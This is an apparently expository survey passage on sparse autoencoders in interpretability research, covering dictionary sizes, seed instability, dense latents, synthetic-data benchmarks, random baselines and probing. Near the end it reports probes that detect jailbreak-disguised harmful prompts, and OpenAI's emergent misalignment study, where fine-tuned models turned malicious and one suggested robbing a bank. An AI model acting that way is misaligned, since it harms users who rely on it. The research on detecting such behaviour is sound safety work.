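Absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general latent's encoder, while hedging adds it. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each level of a Matryoshka dictionary its own weight in the loss, so that the two faults could cancel out. In artificial data with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, weighting each level 0.75 times as much as the next larger one gave better results than standard and ordinary Matryoshka dictionaries on sparse probing, splitting and targeted probe perturbation. Higher weights were better for removing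 spurious correlations, which the researchers could not explain. They also showed that a single weight cannot always balance every pair of features.

Another possible remedy is an orthogonality term, which penalises similarity between decoder directions. It would discourage absorption in the two-feature example, where the decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71. The "short" latent is harder to correct this way, because its similarity to the letter direction was only 0.12. A penalty strong enough to remove such a small similarity would also push apart the directions of features that truly overlap, and some overlap is unavoidable in a dictionary with more directions than dimensions.

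There may be no free remedy. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, analyse a simplified model with perpendicular concepts of equal strength. If each latent represents exactly one concept, then

average error + average number of active latents = average number of concepts present

With five concepts present on average and three latents active, the error is therefore 2. A dictionary with a joint latent for two concepts that usually occur together can have a lower error, because one active latent accounts for both. When the best dictionary at a given sparsity has latents that mix concepts, forcing each latent to represent a single concept must reduce accuracy or sparsity, by an amount that depends on how often concepts occur together in the data. The exact equation depends on strong assumptions, but it explains why slightly worse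 reconstruction can accompany better latents, as it did with Matryoshka.

### Comparing and combining dictionaries of different sizes

If autoencoders found a model's basic units, enlarging the dictionary would eventually stop producing different ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further.

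A test for completeness called stitching moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some latents improve the reconstruction, so they must carry information that the smaller dictionary lacks. Others make it worse because they repeat what is already there, but they can replace similar latents in the smaller dictionary. In dictionaries trained on GPT-2 small, a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the nearest latent in the smaller dictionary roughly separated the two kinds. Of 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no match that close in a dictionary half the size. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding the new latents and then swapping the similar ones turned a dictionary of 768 latents into one of 12,288 step by step, with reconstruction improving on average throughout.

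Some latents in larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, rather than a finer piece of one. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine, although "blue square" is not a basic concept.

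To test whether such latents could be split into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four to describe each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. Given only the parts' descriptions, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary about the size of the meta-SAE.

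This is good evidence that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible units, but weaker evidence about which units the model uses, because the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The unexplained variance could be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

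### Latents that depend on the random seed

Dictionaries of the same size also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They matched the latents of two runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same latent in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

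Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents, learned in separate training runs on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared only 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, while wider dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. Massive activations explain some of the differences between runs, mainly among the latents with the largest effects.

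Latents without a match were harder to interpret on average, but many were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. The latent assigned to it in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10. A single dictionary can therefore miss concepts that another run would find.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues are less pessimistic in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent of one run had a match in the other 95. About 52% were stable, with a match in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. This result is compatible with the figure for Llama, where the dictionary was eight times as wide.

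Gerasimov and colleagues found that setting stable latents to zero harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than setting unstable ones to zero, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents to account for their being active less often. Descriptions of unstable latents also tended to concern spelling, with the word "substring" appearing in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents. These results are reassuring about a dictionary's overall account of a model, but less so for someone looking for a rare concept, because its latent would have little effect on an average token.

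The sparsity rule again mattered. All the dictionaries in the table have 16,384 latents.

| Rule | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

Autoencoders using ReLU with an L1 penalty were by far the most stable but had the worst reconstruction. More training did not eliminate the unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

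Combining runs is one way to get stability without the loss in accuracy. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and did about as well on SAEBench. However, this method requires training several dictionaries to get one, and selecting for recurrence excludes rare but meaningful latents of the kind Paulo and Belrose found. A simpler ensemble keeps every latent from every run, including the rare ones, but the resulting dictionary is several times as large and full of duplicates.

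### Features that occupy more than one dimension

Unstable latents, which don't recur across training runs, may be different descriptions of the same subspace. In Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries, they occupied fewer dimensions than stable ones, and the main directions they covered in one run also accounted for the unstable latents of other runs. This subspace still took up around 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so finding it again in another run reveals much less about the model than finding the same latent again would.

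In a test on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 features had their own directions and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 in almost every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Features sharing a plane are therefore a possible cause of instability, though the researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

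Some features in real models are two-dimensional, such as the circle for the days of the week. Leask and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and others that found this circle in a group of GPT-2 latents. Many different sets of latents can cover the plane of such a circle equally well. Three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can express any point in the plane with at most two active, and so can three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The nearest directions in the two sets have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so by the usual test the two dictionaries would have no latents in common, even though they describe the same plane.

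In such cases, the group of latents is the meaningful unit, and a description of any single latent will be partly arbitrary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* likewise argues that a concept with several dimensions can have several valid sets of latents, so differences between runs are expected. An orthogonality term would not determine which set is right, because rotating a set doesn't change the angles between its latents.

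### Densely active latents

Sparse autoencoders also learn some dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and are hard to interpret. Frequently active latents can make up a large part of the reconstruction. In the autoencoders that Zhang and Wang examined, the ten most frequently active latents typically accounted for 7.8% of the total activation on an input, but over 30% in some dictionaries.

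Researchers disagree about whether dense latents are defects. Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions. Gao and colleagues found such pairs in GPT-2 small, where the less active latent always seemed uninterpretable. They conjectured that training had gone wrong and that this latent only cancels mistaken activity in the other. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) instead suggest that the pairs exist because a latent's activation cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line.

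Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the model or from the training of the autoencoder. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents, the new autoencoder still learned dense latents. The dense signal is therefore in the activations, and a penalty that forces dense latents out of the dictionary would not remove it. The autoencoder would have to leave the signal out of its reconstruction or spread it over latents that fire less often.

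Some of these signals have a clear role. In early layers, some dense latents tracked the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others distinguished nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words. In the last layers, some promoted next tokens that begin with a particular letter, while others affected how certain the model's prediction was. Gao and colleagues also found dense latents in GPT-2 small that became more or less active as a text went on.

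Some latents in the middle layers seemed to change meaning from text to text. One pair of opposite latents separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with this pair and had a language model judge which latent each continuation matched. The judge was undecided in 4% of cases when it saw examples from the same text, but in 71% when the examples came from other texts. The pair may mark whichever topic is current, in which case no fixed description of either latent could be right, or it may represent some general property that nobody has recognised.

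The retraining test does not show that each dense latent is a feature. Dense latents are often active together, so an autoencoder could span the right subspace with the wrong directions, as it can with a circle. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The researchers were able to explain fewer than half of the dense latents they studied.

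## Tests against known answers and random baselines

The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers can't count how many of them a dictionary has found. Instead, they can prove what an autoencoder would learn from activations with an assumed structure, or train one on data or models whose true features they already know.

### Recovery in theory

Most theoretical work assumes that an activation x has the form

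x = Ds

where the columns of D are the feature directions and s lists the features' strengths, most of them zero. Recovery can mean finding the columns of D, or also finding the right strengths for each activation. The order of the latents doesn't matter, and spare latents may stay unused.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed a ReLU autoencoder with no biases and no sparsity penalty, whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. They assumed that features occur independently and that overlapping directions form opposite pairs or polygons, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy models. Under these assumptions, the matrix of true feature directions, D, is one of the best possible decoders, so the autoencoder can get every direction right but still get the strengths wrong. For example, three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and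 strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 produce the activation (0.5, 0.2), which the autoencoder encodes as latents of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Feature 2 was the strongest but now looks weaker than feature 1, and feature 3 appears to be absent. No encoder could reliably do better, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation.

Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit where each feature is almost always absent, so that no input has more than one active feature. This condition is much stricter than each feature being rare. If a model has thousands of rare, independent features and an average of 20 are active on each input, the chance that an input has exactly one active feature is about 4 in 100 million. The guarantee therefore does not cover language models, although recovery may still be approximately right when feature directions overlap only slightly.

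For less sparse features, Cui and colleagues propose a reweighted loss, ‖Γ(x − x̂)‖², where the diagonal matrix Γ gives more weight to coordinates that mix fewer features. They cannot observe the mixing, so they estimate it from variance. In a test with 200 artificial features in 20 dimensions, the reweighted loss improved estimates of feature strength when features were not very sparse. On Pythia-160M, it raised automated interpretability scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points over 12 layers. However, those scores are weak evidence that an autoencoder has recovered the true features, as the random baselines below show.

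*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) changes the training algorithm instead. In controlled experiments, the researchers found that a latent reliably learns a single feature when it is active about as often as that feature occurs, which they call neuron resonance. A latent's bias controls how often it is active, because fewer inputs exceed the cut-off when the bias is lower. Their algorithm adjusts the biases during training to keep activity suitably sparse, and they prove that it recovers every feature if the data follow their statistical model. A practical version, Group Bias Adaptation, outperformed benchmark methods on language models with up to 2 billion parameters. The proof does not extend to these language models, because nobody knows whether their activations follow the statistical model.

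### When the best dictionary mixes concepts

A better algorithm cannot help if a wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the right one. Mencattini and colleagues work out when this happens in a small case with three concepts and two latents, both of which can be active at once. The dictionary can either give two concepts a latent each and ignore the third, or use one latent for a pair of concepts and the other for the third. The table applies their formula to equally common concepts.

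| Each concept present | Pair present together | Error with two single-concept latents | Error with a joint latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of inputs | 36% (independent) | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 1% (independent) | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 4% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 6% | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The joint latent wins when each concept in the pair occurs with the other more often than without it. Correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. The joint latent wins in the top row, where the concepts are uncorrelated, and loses at 4%, where they are correlated. The sharp switch comes partly from assuming that a latent contains a concept either fully or not at all. In Chanin and colleagues' work on hedging, latents could, and did, contain a fraction of a correlated feature.

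A theorem about the best dictionary may not describe a trained one, because training may not reach the best dictionary. When one feature occurs only with another, theory predicts that the best dictionary includes a latent that merges the two. Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data, and they formed no such latents and did not recover the true features either. Only 215 of 51,200 possible matches between a true feature and a latent (0.42%) reached a cosine similarity of 0.95. Doubling the training time in the best-aligned 256-latent setting raised the median similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia then trained 3,300 more autoencoders with a faster, more common optimiser, covering every planned combination of nesting, penalty and dictionary size. None recovered the whole dictionary, and the best combination found 4.6% of the features. These results don't refute the theory,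 because it assumes an exact search for the latent values, which a ReLU encoder does not perform.

Real activations break many of the assumptions behind these results:

| Assumption | Where it appears | Real activations |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature has one direction | Cui and colleagues, Mencattini and colleagues, Plascencia | Some features form circles or other curved shapes |
| Features occur independently | Cui and colleagues | Concepts occur together, exclude each other and form hierarchies |
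| At most one feature is active | Cui and colleagues, for full recovery | Measurements on two small models suggest about 200 |
| Directions are perpendicular, or never overlap positively | Mencattini and colleagues; Cui and colleagues | Crowded directions can overlap positively or negatively |
| Active concepts all have the same strength | Mencattini and colleagues | Strength varies from input to input |

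### Recovery rates on artificial data

Conjecture's encouraging early test had only twice as many features as dimensions. Later tests have many more features per dimension. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) put 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each autoencoder the correct width and L0.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK's success means the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other three failed for some other reason. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every input allows fewer alternative solutions.

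They then gave the features different frequencies, from about 1 in 300,000 inputs to 1 in 16, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An autoencoder can therefore miss most of the features and still describe a typical activation fairly well.

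These features were independent of one another. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 features active at a time. Some features are correlated, and 10,880 belong to trees in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. The standard test uses dictionaries of 4,096 latents, because a real model probably has more features than any dictionary has latents.

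Each latent is scored as a detector by comparing its activity with that of the true feature closest to its decoder direction. Matryoshka had the highest average F1 score of any design, about 0.88, but reconstructed the activations poorly. Probes trained with labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect them. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but activate falsely more often.

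Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor latents, the opposite of Matryoshka. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved but its latents matched the true features less well, apparently because it used accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. This supports Bricken and colleagues' worry about more powerful encoders.

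Every feature in this test is a single direction by construction, so researchers cannot blame an autoencoder's failures on features that are not, as they sometimes do elsewhere. But a dictionary with a quarter as many latents as there are features cannot represent them all, so hedging is expected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as part of the problem that a good design has to solve. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, so a design that wins on this test still has to be tested on real activations.

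### Which scores track recovery

Artificial data can also test the measures in SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* applies versions of three of them to 35 autoencoders trained on the data from *SynthSAEBench*. To measure true recovery, it pairs each latent with a different feature and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. These averages ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The table shows the rank correlation between each benchmark score and true recovery.

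| Measure | With few latents | With many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, using 1 or 16 latents | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, removing 10 or 500 | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal, removing 10 or 500 | 0.65 | −0.64 |

The probing figures are for concepts that combine features inside and outside the set the dictionary should cover. Probing was the most reliable of the three measures, but its scores can saturate. With 16 latents, almost every autoencoder detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though true recovery varied widely.

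A perfect dictionary scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries, even when the test removed only 10 latents. On Gemma 2 2B, scores on this measure and on targeted probe perturbation fell during training when the tests removed 500 latents. The earlier evidence for Matryoshka designs from these two measures therefore deserves less weight, though the designs' good F1 scores on artificial data don't depend on either measure.

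Small differences between designs are hard to detect even with better measures. In a comparison of four similar Matryoshka designs on Gemma 2 2B, each trained from three random seeds, only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between the designs that clearly exceeded noise. Four of the seven measured reconstruction.

Mencattini and colleagues tested the measures without artificial data. Their theory predicts that when one dictionary is both sparser and more accurate than another, it will be at least as polysemantic. For TopK autoencoders on Gemma, automated interpretability scores contradicted this prediction in 89% of pairs and sparse probing scores in 35%, compared with 50% expected from a random score. But the prediction applies to the best possible dictionary for a given accuracy and sparsity. Trained dictionaries may be far from the best, so a contradiction does not prove that the score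 is flawed.

### Autoencoders on random transformers

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so an autoencoder trained on it cannot find learned concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used such transformers as a baseline for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with their untrained starting versions and with two versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size, one of which kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, they ran the trained models on random vectors instead of token embeddings, drawing a new vector each time a token appeared.

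They trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents on each version and had a language model describe 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

The control suggests that this happens because a random transformer still gives the same token a similar vector each time. An autoencoder can therefore learn a latent for the word "stop", and a language model can easily describe it. Drawing new vectors destroys this consistency. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if latents become more abstract. In the random models, latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

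A good fuzzing score cannot distinguish a latent for an abstract concept from one for a single word, so the equal scores do not mean that the two sets of latents are equally informative about learned computation. The autoencoder has not necessarily failed on the random model either, since a latent for a token may correctly describe the little that such a model does.

Other work has found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues' interpretability scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in a trained chess model than in a random one. They suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike many concepts in language, may not be sparse in the input, so a random network would not simply pass them on.

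### Frozen and shuffled dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but randomised part of the autoencoder. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder directions. In a third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They trained these autoencoders, with 73,728 latents, on 500 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

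At an L0 of 160, a fully trained JumpReLU autoencoder explained 85% of the variance. The figure was 79% with a soft-frozen decoder, 58% with a frozen decoder and 60% with a frozen encoder. For BatchTopK, the average interpretability score was 0.90 with full training and 0.88 with a soft-frozen decoder. A single latent could identify labelled concepts with 70% accuracy in both the fully trained and frozen-decoder versions at an L0 of 225, and with 65% accuracy in the frozen-encoder version. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, but some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance.

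On RAVEL, the fact-editing test in SAEBench, the trained BatchTopK autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74 at higher L0 values. The soft-frozen version reached 0.78, while the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the frozen encoder 0.63 at an L0 of 160.

The closest matches to full training mostly come from the soft-frozen decoder, which can still learn a good deal about the model's features. Without exceeding the limit on how far it can move, a decoder direction can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to its starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Even when the decoder is completely frozen, the encoder is still trained and can learn to activate each latent in a consistent set of contexts. That is enough for a clear description and a good probing score, since neither depends on the decoder direction.

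*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* demonstrates this last point with a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents. One altered version shuffles the decoder directions between latents, and another replaces the encoder and decoder with random weights but keeps L0 about the same.

| Measure | Original | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing accuracy, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
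| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The shuffling did not change the probing or interpretability scores, so these scores cannot show that a latent's decoder direction represents the concept in its description. The scores fell when the encoder was also random, so they do measure some effect of training the autoencoder.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a judgment of sparse autoencoders. They propose training frozen versions of any new design alongside it, and counting a score as evidence of learned features only if the design clearly beats the frozen versions. By that standard, the drop on RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290 is better evidence for the original dictionary than its interpretability score of 0.790, because the drop shows that the pairing of encoder and decoder directions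 affects the model's answers.

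## Using latents to detect known concepts and discover unknown ones

A dictionary is useful in practice if it does a job better than simpler methods, even if its latents are not a model's true features. One such job is detection, in which the user knows the concept, such as toxic language, and has labelled examples of it. Another is discovery, in which the user has a question, such as why a model has begun to give malicious answers, but does not know which concept to look for. Latents have usually done worse than simpler methods at detection, but their record at discovery is better.

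### Sparse probing on 113 tasks

The usual tool for detecting a known concept is a linear probe, a classifier that learns from labelled examples how much to weight each entry of an activation. Sparse probing trains the classifier on a small set of latents instead. Latents cannot contain information that the activation lacks, so sparse probing offers little advantage when good training data are plentiful. It might do better with poor data, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents is less likely to fit accidental patterns.

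In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They took Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text and encoded it with Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on them. The competing methods, which included logistic regression and small neural networks, used the raw activations. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example (0.5 is guessing).

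With so many probes, some sparse probe will win on some task by luck. The researchers therefore imagined a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and asked whether this person's test scores improve when sparse probes are among the options. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Harder conditions did not help:

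| Condition | Range tested | Effect of using latents |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

In one of the shifted tasks, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the test texts, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent was not active on the French phrase at all.

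Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for latents on one dataset when it used each latent's highest value over the whole text instead of its value at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, and sparse probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to draw on. Newer autoencoder designs, including Matryoshka, brought no statistically significant improvement. Latents also lost to simple baselines at detection in AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts.

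### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a similar result in March 2025 on a task closer to safety work. They trained probes to recognise prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, even when the prompt includes a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past a model's refusals. They also made harmless prompts look harmful, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. The 3,850 prompts in the final test came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises absent from training.

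A linear probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. The best single latent could not fit the training set. About 20 latents could, and they did well on new prompts of the familiar kinds but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the autoencoder discarded information that mattered mainly for generalisation, where the team had expected latents to have the advantage. On familiar data, a linear probe trained on the reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the real activations, but on the unfamiliar prompts it scored 0.048 lower.

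This and negative results from other groups on steering and on removing knowledge from models led the team to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues thought the method was unlikely to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in it, but they did not call it useless.

### Objections to the detection tests

Several critics replied that these tests evaluate dictionaries on the wrong task. In the comments on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels's summary of their study, one reader argued that even an ideal dictionary might lose to a linear probe. A concept that people define may not match any single feature of the model, so detecting it could require a weighted mixture of many features, which a linear probe can learn directly. A commenter on the DeepMind study similarly suggested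 that a latent might capture the model's own notion of harm, which differs slightly from the benchmark's. Predicting whether the model will refuse would then be a fairer test than predicting the benchmark's labels.

This is a good defence of latents as descriptions of a model, but it doesn't answer the practical criticism, because someone who monitors a chatbot needs to detect harm as people define it. Another objection is that Kantamneni and colleagues used the same layer for every task, which is easier to fix. Someone replying in the same discussion agreed that this slightly favours ordinary probes, but doubted that it makes much difference.

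The researcher Sam Marks described a different case, where the concept is known but no labelled data isolate it. For example, a classifier might guess people's professions partly from their gender, when profession and gender go together in all the available examples. Training a probe for gender alone would require examples that separate the two. A user with a dictionary could instead read the descriptions of its latents and remove the latents for gender. Marks acknowledged that deleting certain tokens also works well on the best-known task of this kind, so the practical advantage of using latents remains unproven.

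DeepMind's team has continued to release trained autoencoders, though *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental research on them has a lower priority. McDougall and colleagues attribute the Gemma Scope 2 release to a surge of work using autoencoders to study how models carry out complex behaviour. In December 2025, the team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that autoencoders are powerful for unsupervised discovery, but that a researcher who knows what they want to study should build a dataset instead. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

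### Why discovery tolerates unreliable latents

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) uses the same distinction between known and unknown concepts to explain why the method fails at some tasks and succeeds at others. Latents do worse than other methods on tasks such as detection and steering, where the user supplies the concept. They do well when the task is to find the concept, which may be a familiar one, such as surprise, as long as the user did not know beforehand that it was the relevant one.

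Their main argument is that a latent's errors do more harm in detection than in discovery. If a latent for protests is inactive on a third of the headlines about protests, a detector built on it misses that third. But the same latent can still lead someone to the idea that protest headlines attract more readers. They can then test the idea without the latent, by labeling the headlines for protest directly. If the idea is wrong, the test will show it, and they will have lost only some time.

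However, the check cannot reveal concepts that the dictionary lacks, and rare features are the ones most often missing, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that nothing is there. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that their division may be too neat, since latents have had some success with known concepts. They note that some researchers consider steering and detection the more important problems.

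Some of the best-known discoveries concern how a model reaches an answer. Peng and colleagues describe work by Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic, who used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to study a model writing a rhyming couplet. After the first line ended in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in that word. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions on the latents confirmed it. A researcher could have trained a probe for "rabbit", but only after thinking to look for it.

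### Generating hypotheses from text

The same approach can reveal patterns in data that are unrelated to a language model's behaviour. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) look for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. They train a TopK autoencoder on text embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a whole text. They then use a regression with an L1 penalty to select a few latents that predict the outcome, and a language model to describe each one. Two of the resulting hypotheses were that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more clicks and that those with a question for the reader get fewer.

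The description may predict the outcome less well than the latent does, and Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Let the outcome lie between 0 and 1, and let S be the difference in its average between texts that have a property and texts that do not. Then

S(description) ≥ S(latent) − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower share of texts without the property)

where the property is either activating the latent or fitting the description. Suppose that the outcome averages 0.70 on texts that activate the latent and 0.50 on the rest, so that S is 0.20. If 5% of texts activate the latent, and precision and recall are both 0.90, δ is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. The description must then separate the outcomes by at least 0.095. But published descriptions are often less accurate. With the average recall of 0.64 mentioned earlier, δ is at least 0.36 and the guarantee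 is empty in this example. A hypothesis therefore needs its own test on labelled texts.

On headlines, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews, 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, while none of three baselines produced more than 24 significant hypotheses. The method was also more than ten times as fast as recent methods in which a language model proposes the hypotheses, at less than a tenth of the cost. This evidence comes from the method's inventors, the same five people who wrote the position paper. A significant hypothesis may also reflect some other variable, such as a headline's topic. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this by selecting latents in a way that accounts for variables the researcher names.

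Comparing the outputs of two language models works in much the same way. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grok 4 asked the user for more context or detail more often than GPT-5, by 45.6 percentage points. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an account of the same project, compares latents to tags attached to each text. Peng and colleagues also cite a study that used latents to examine the human preference data used to train chatbots. It found that raters often favoured toxic replies and marked down replies that stressed environmental sustainability.

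### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

In 2025, researchers found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Nothing in the training data obviously explains this behavior, so the OpenAI researchers had no concept to probe for.

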